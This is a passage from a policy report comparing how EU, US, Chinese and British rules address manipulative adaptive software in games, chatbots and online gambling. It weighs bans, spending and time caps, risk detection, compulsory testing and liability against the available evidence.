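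These protections address serious dangers but don't restrict most persuasion. A chatbot could keep an adult talking by promising one more story, or learn which users respond to flattery, without breaking SB 243. The duties to minors also depend on the operator knowing a user's age, so they share some of the weakness of Article 13 of the EU proposal.

### The trials over social media design

American courts can hold a company responsible for harm caused by its product's design even if no specific law bans that design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms were designed to be addictive and had damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

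Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from claims over what their users post. The same approach could work against a game or chatbot whose design harms its users. The jury could decide based on what had happened to one person, so it did not need a general definition of addictive design. But each new claimant must prove that a product contributed substantially to their own injury, and one verdict does not bind other juries.

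Also in March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The case was mainly about children's safety on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about it. The case shows that consumer law can lead to large penalties, but it is less relevant to software that learns to keep people online.

### China's rules on algorithms

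China regulates what these systems optimise for more directly than the EU or the United States. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, prohibit models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Companies must let people turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the system uses to describe them. Companies also may not use algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms for customers based on their preferences or purchasing habits.

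These rules could cover the software in the example of two offers without proof that the company knew which players were vulnerable. They could also cover matchmaking or the timing of rewards. But they don't define excessive spending or give a way to measure it, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. The maximum fine under the rules is 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), which a successful game could earn in minutes, although other Chinese laws allow larger penalties.

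In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like chatbots. Under the draft, companies could not design them to replace users' social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. A chatbot would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companion services would have to offer an easy way to leave and could not obstruct users who wanted to go. These exit rules would apply directly to the replies in the farewell experiment, which neither the AI Act nor SB 243 clearly covers.

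### What each law covers

The table compares the main rules by which part of an adaptive system they cover. A dash means the law has no significant rule of that kind for these systems.

| Law and status | Inputs | Objective | Interface | Price or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (in force) | — | Bans manipulation or exploitation as an aim, if significant harm is likely | Bans manipulative techniques, if significant harm is likely | Applies even to unintended effects, if significant harm is likely |
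| EU Digital Services Act (in force) | Limits profiling for advertisements | Largest platforms must assess risks from recommender systems | Bans manipulative design on platforms, with exceptions | Largest platforms must reduce serious risks |
| EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Limits profiling for advertisements and some prices | — | Bans manipulative design; requires off switches, odds and real-money values | Bans harmful personalised prices for people known to be minors or vulnerable; bans paid loot boxes for minors |
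| EU KIDS Act, companion rules (proposed) | — | — | Limits simulated relationships | Aims to prevent emotional dependency in minors |
| New York pricing law (in force) | Applies when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price | — | Requires a notice | Does not limit the price |
| California SB 243 (in force) | — | — | Requires AI notices, and break reminders for known minors | Requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts |
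| US negligence claims | — | Can be evidence of negligence | Can cover harmful design | Compensates people who prove injury |
| China's algorithm rules (in force) | Let users delete labels and turn off personalisation | Ban models that induce addiction or excessive spending | Require a way to turn off recommendations | Ban unreasonable differences in price |
| China's chatbot rules (December 2025 draft) | — | Ban dependence as a design goal | Require break reminders and an easy exit | Require help for users in crisis |

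## What form should rules for adaptive systems take?

When software sets the terms for each player, an inspector who plays a game for an hour doesn't see what everyone else sees. Loot box rules assume that a game treats all its players alike, so bans, published odds and age ratings all work less well on such a system, though each still has some use.

### Loot box rules on a system that changes

A ban takes away one of the software's options without changing its objective. Suppose a game can show each player a loot box, a limited-time bundle or a bonus for daily play, and a new law bans the loot box. The software will keep trying the other two and learn which earns more from the people who used to buy boxes, without anyone at the company having to look for a loophole. A ban is still the simplest rule for a feature that is harmful no matter which player sees it, and inspectors can check compliance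 cheaply.

Published odds are less informative when players pay different prices. If each box has a 1% chance of containing an item, a player needs 100 boxes on average to get it, which costs €100 at €1 a box and €200 at €2. Publishing odds still helps regulators catch companies that lie about them. For an adaptive shop, a closer equivalent to publishing odds would be to publish the range of prices and offers the software can choose from, and how many players received each one.

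Age ratings don't protect adults, and many of the people at risk are adults. In the German survey of pay-to-win games, the average buyer was 43. But a rating can determine which games have to follow stricter rules, so that companies don't need to check every player's age.

### Limits on data and objectives

One way to stop software from exploiting people is to keep it from learning much about them. A company cannot use someone's debts or illness to target them if it has no information about either, and a regulator can check which data a system receives more easily than how it uses that data.

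Unfortunately, ordinary use reveals a great deal. In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could recognise customers with severe gambling problems at two Australian betting sites. The software did about as well with 30 days of account records as with six months. The most useful facts were the customer's age, deposits per active day, average bet and days since the last bet. A game that sells things has similar records of purchases and play.

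Limiting data can also make players harder to protect, because a company can use the same records to notice that someone is in trouble. A more precise rule would restrict how companies use the data. For example, it could let a company use a run of late-night purchases to decide when to pause offers, but not to decide which offers to make. Outsiders would find this hard to verify unless the company kept the system that pauses offers separate from the one that chooses them.

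A law could instead limit what the software is designed to optimise, by forbidding companies to optimise for spending by minors or by people who show signs of harm. This would cover even offers that nobody has thought of yet. But a company could choose a permitted objective that leads to the same result. In the puzzle game experiment, easier levels led people to play more and then spend more. Software designed to maximise rounds played could therefore raise spending even if spending is not part of its objective.

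There is little evidence on how well such limits work, although China has banned algorithms that induce excessive spending since 2022. The easiest limit to enforce would be to show all minors the same offers at the same prices, which an inspector could check with a few test accounts. Protecting adults who show signs of harm is harder, because someone has to identify them first.

### Features that start switched off

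Rules could require personalised offers, autoplay and streaks to be off by default, whereas the EU's proposed off switches would leave them on unless the user changes the setting. The argument for off by default is that someone about to overspend is unlikely to open a settings menu first.

The main objection is that many people like these features and would lose them because they didn't get around to changing the default. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. The social media experiment gives her some support, because many participants wanted limits. But a company could undermine the default by repeatedly asking users to change it, and adaptive software could learn when they are most likely to agree.

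### Caps on time and spending

A spending cap works even if nobody understands the software. If the cap is €50 a month, a player can't spend €60 that month, whatever offers they see.

The largest test of a time cap comes from China. From November 2019, game companies had to stop under-18s from playing for more than 90 minutes a day (three hours on public holidays) or at any time between 10 pm and 8 am. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, compared the 11 weeks before the change with the 11 weeks after. Their data covered 7 billion hours of play and 2.4 billion player profiles from games made with Unity, a common development tool.

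The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. In an average week, the share of profiles with heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. The odds of heavy play increased by 14%, but they had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice. Belgium, Poland and Sweden had larger increases over the same period. The study therefore found no credible evidence that the limits reduced heavy play overall, and no good evidence that they backfired.

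The study's main weakness is that its records did not include ages. The Chinese company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time in its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of heavy players, and every one of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Heavy play often changed by more than that from one week to the next. So although the data can rule out a large overall fall, they cannot rule out a large fall among children.

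Most of the games also came from smaller studios, some of which may have ignored the law or attracted players whom the big companies had turned away. Zendle and colleagues still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, because children could borrow an adult's account and thousands of small companies are hard to police.

In September 2021, China cut the time minors may play online games to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, report a survey of 2,715 young people with an average age of about 11. Their reported playing time fell from 60 minutes a day to 44, and 93.6% complied with the limit.

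These two results are hard to reconcile. Playing 44 minutes a day adds up to about five hours a week, while the law allowed three in an ordinary week. The figure could include offline games, which may explain the difference. Children may also have understated any play that broke the law. The survey is reasonable evidence that many younger children cut back, but it provides less evidence about the older teenagers most able to get around the rule.

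Britain has capped stakes on online slot machines at £5 per spin for adults since April 2025, and at £2 for 18- to 24-year-olds since May 2025. The UK government justified the limits in *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots* by linking these games to large losses, long sessions and binge play.

The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, before the limits took effect. Slots revenue, which is what players lose, rose by 12% to £773 million, while the number of active accounts rose by 6%. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and sessions of over an hour became 12% less common. But some companies had changed how they measure a session, and revenue might have grown faster without the limits. The Commission expects the first findings of a formal evaluation by the end of 2026.

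A stake limit slows people's losses without restricting how many times they bet. If a similar limit applied to the price of each in-game purchase, adaptive software could respond by selling cheaper items more often. A monthly spending cap would prevent this, but any single figure would be too high for someone with €20 to spare and needlessly low for a wealthy collector. A player could also reach the cap in one game and keep spending in another.

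### What British gambling companies must do

A more flexible approach is to make companies look for people at risk and protect them. Online gambling companies in Britain already have this duty. Under the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, a condition of most online licences, they must monitor every customer from the moment the account opens. They have to consider at least seven kinds of evidence:

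- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending
- time spent gambling
- gambling behaviour
- contact that the customer starts
- use of tools for managing gambling, such as deposit limits
- account details, such as frequent changes of payment method

The company must then respond in proportion to the risk. Mild signs call for early, tailored action. If the signs are strong, the company must stop marketing to the customer, withhold new bonuses and use automated processes to act quickly. A person must review each automated decision, and the customer can contest it. The company must also check whether its approach works and be able to show the regulator the results. However, the company defines which signs count as strong.

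Two kinds of financial check supplement this monitoring. Both depend on net deposits, the money a customer pays in minus what they take out.

| Check | Net deposits that trigger it | Information used | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial vulnerability check | £150 in 30 days | Public records, such as bankruptcies and court judgments over debts | In force |
| Financial risk assessment, first stage | Over £5,000 in 24 hours (£2,500 for high-risk groups such as under-25s) | Credit records, such as arrears and defaults | No start date yet |
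| Financial risk assessment, final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days (£750 or £2,000 for under-25s) | Credit records, such as arrears and defaults | No start date yet |

The vulnerability check began in August 2024 with a threshold of £500, which the Gambling Commission lowered to £150 in February 2025. *Financial vulnerability checks* (Webster and Sutcliffe, 2026) reports that companies checked about 7% of active accounts in three months at the higher threshold. They got 78% of results within ten minutes, and most said the information was useful. These early findings do not show whether the checks reduced anyone's losses.

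The risk assessment checks for serious debt problems without examining a customer's income, and people who cross the threshold can continue to gamble. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that fewer than 3% of accounts would need an assessment, and that 97% of those customers would not have to do anything. The high spenders in the pilot were two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted on a debt in the past year.

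Evans (2026) reported in *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’* that the industry objected to the plan, partly because credit agencies hold inconsistent data. Rhodes (2026) answers in *Financial risk assessments update* that where the agencies differ, the most likely error is to underestimate a customer's difficulties. The regulator will confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*.

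Regulators could not simply copy these thresholds for games. Heavy spenders in the Austrian survey of pupils averaged €84 a month, well below £150. A threshold low enough to include them would require checking many more people over much smaller sums.

### How well detection works

In the Australian study, customers also completed the PGSI questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the models' predictions with the customers' answers. Heirene and colleagues report that the models correctly flagged 65–76% of the high-risk customers but wrongly flagged 16–29% of the others. Only a third to a half of the people flagged were at high risk.

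With account data alone, the software would rank a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a lower-risk one about 75% of the time. This rose to 85% when the software also used customers' answers about how satisfied they were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they had.

False alarms become a bigger problem when fewer people are at risk. Suppose a game has 100,000 players, 2% of them at high risk, and its software correctly flags 70% of that group but wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It would flag 1,400 of the 2,000 high-risk players along with 19,600 others, so fewer than 7% of its warnings would be correct. Locking all these accounts would be unreasonable, but pausing personalised offers might be acceptable because it would do little harm to the wrongly flagged players.

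It is also hard to know how accurate these systems are. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, notes that studies judge them against substitutes for a clinical diagnosis. A customer who closes an account, for instance, may have a gambling problem or may just be bored. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) proposes standard datasets and measures so that regulators and companies can at least compare systems.

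### When the same data serves marketing

A company can use the same records to identify customers in trouble and to predict who is likely to respond to a bonus. It may lose a great deal of money by protecting its most profitable customers, so it has a reason not to identify too many of them as being in trouble.

Figures from the French gambling regulator suggest how strong that reason can be (ANJ, 2026). The regulator receives the records of all online gambling accounts and has built a detection algorithm that uses 23 signs of risk. The algorithm identified 600,000 people, or 8.7% of registered players, as highly likely to be problem gamblers. The gambling companies had found only 89,000 in 2025, although that was almost three times as many as the year before.

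The people the algorithm identified supplied 60% of the companies' revenue. If the companies helped them to halve their losses, total revenue would fall by 30%. Some of this concentration comes from the method, since the algorithm uses financial transactions and so tends to pick out heavy spenders. ANJ also warns that the tool does not give an exact count of problem gamblers. But even the narrower group it considers clearly excessive, about 300,000 people, is more than three times the number the companies found.

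Counting how often companies intervene is a poor way to check on them, because a company can increase the total by sending more automated messages. In Britain, quarterly contacts with customers over possible harm rose by 32% in a year to 5.2 million, but most were automated, and direct contacts fell by 9%.

Britain plans to ban companies from using the new credit information for commercial purposes. That would keep a customer's arrears out of marketing, but companies could still use betting records to choose offers for anyone without strong signs of harm. A regulator with its own algorithm, as in France, can at least see how many people a company has missed. AlphaGalileo's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* describes another such algorithm, which researchers developed with the Spanish regulator. The code is public, so regulators elsewhere can adapt it.

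### Compulsory testing and liability

A law could require large companies to compare an adaptive system with a fixed version, measure overspending and give the results to a regulator. Such a test can detect harm from a technique that no law has named. Companies would design their own tests, however, and might make them too short or measure the wrong thing. The regulator could reduce this problem by approving the plan in advance and receiving the underlying data.

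Gambling regulation offers only partial evidence for this option. British companies must already evaluate their protections, but they choose the method. The French results show that a regulator can learn much more from complete records than from companies' reports. Neither example shows that compulsory testing reduces harm.

Another option is to make companies pay for harm they could have foreseen. They know more about their systems than any regulator does, so they are better able to find the cheapest precaution. But the injured person must usually prove that the system caused the loss, and compensation comes only after the damage. The verdict against Meta and YouTube shows that such claims can succeed in the United States. In Britain, the High Court has ruled that gambling companies do not owe their customers a duty of care, despite licence conditions that seem to imply one.

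Liability alone could also reward companies for not knowing about harm, as could the EU's proposed rule on harmful prices. Compulsory testing would make it harder for a company to claim it had no reason to expect harm. Liability and testing would therefore probably work better together, provided the regulator could reject tests too weak to detect harm.

### The case against intervention

Adults spend money on many hobbies that look wasteful to other people, and they can buy a car without anyone examining their debts. Rhodes responds that Parliament has long regulated gambling partly because it can cause harm. This argument is less convincing for games, where most people spend little and the evidence of harm is weaker.

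Respect for adult choice is a good argument against low spending caps but a poor one against testing, which takes nothing away from players. The argument also depends on people buying what they want on reflection, and the social media experiment suggests that many people use products more than they would choose to in advance.

Strict rules could also remove useful personalisation. Requiring a fixed shop for everyone, for example, would end personal discounts along with the exploitation. Regulators could instead let companies keep any adaptation that passes a test for harm, though this would favour companies that can afford to run the test.

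Age and income checks reduce privacy for everyone they cover, including the majority who are in no danger. British gambling companies already have to verify their customers' identities, but game companies that began doing so would collect identity documents or credit data from people who might spend €5. Some protections avoid this. For example, a company could impose a short pause after any player makes several purchases in quick succession, without knowing anyone's age or income.

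Small studios would find many of these duties difficult. The Chinese records contained more than a million game identifiers, which Zendle and colleagues think came from tens of thousands of companies. The smallest companies may be unable to run reliable age checks, and no regulator could inspect them all. Xiao and Park note that South Korea exempts companies with average annual revenue below ₩100 million (about $72,000) from its odds rule. An exemption can push players towards exempt games, so it suits some duties better than others. It makes most sense for compulsory testing, because a game with a few thousand players could not produce a reliable result.

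Even a small studio may rent powerful adaptive software from a supplier. British gambling companies remain responsible for monitoring customers even when a supplier runs part of the service. For games, it would be cheaper to require the supplier to test its software once for all the studios that use it.
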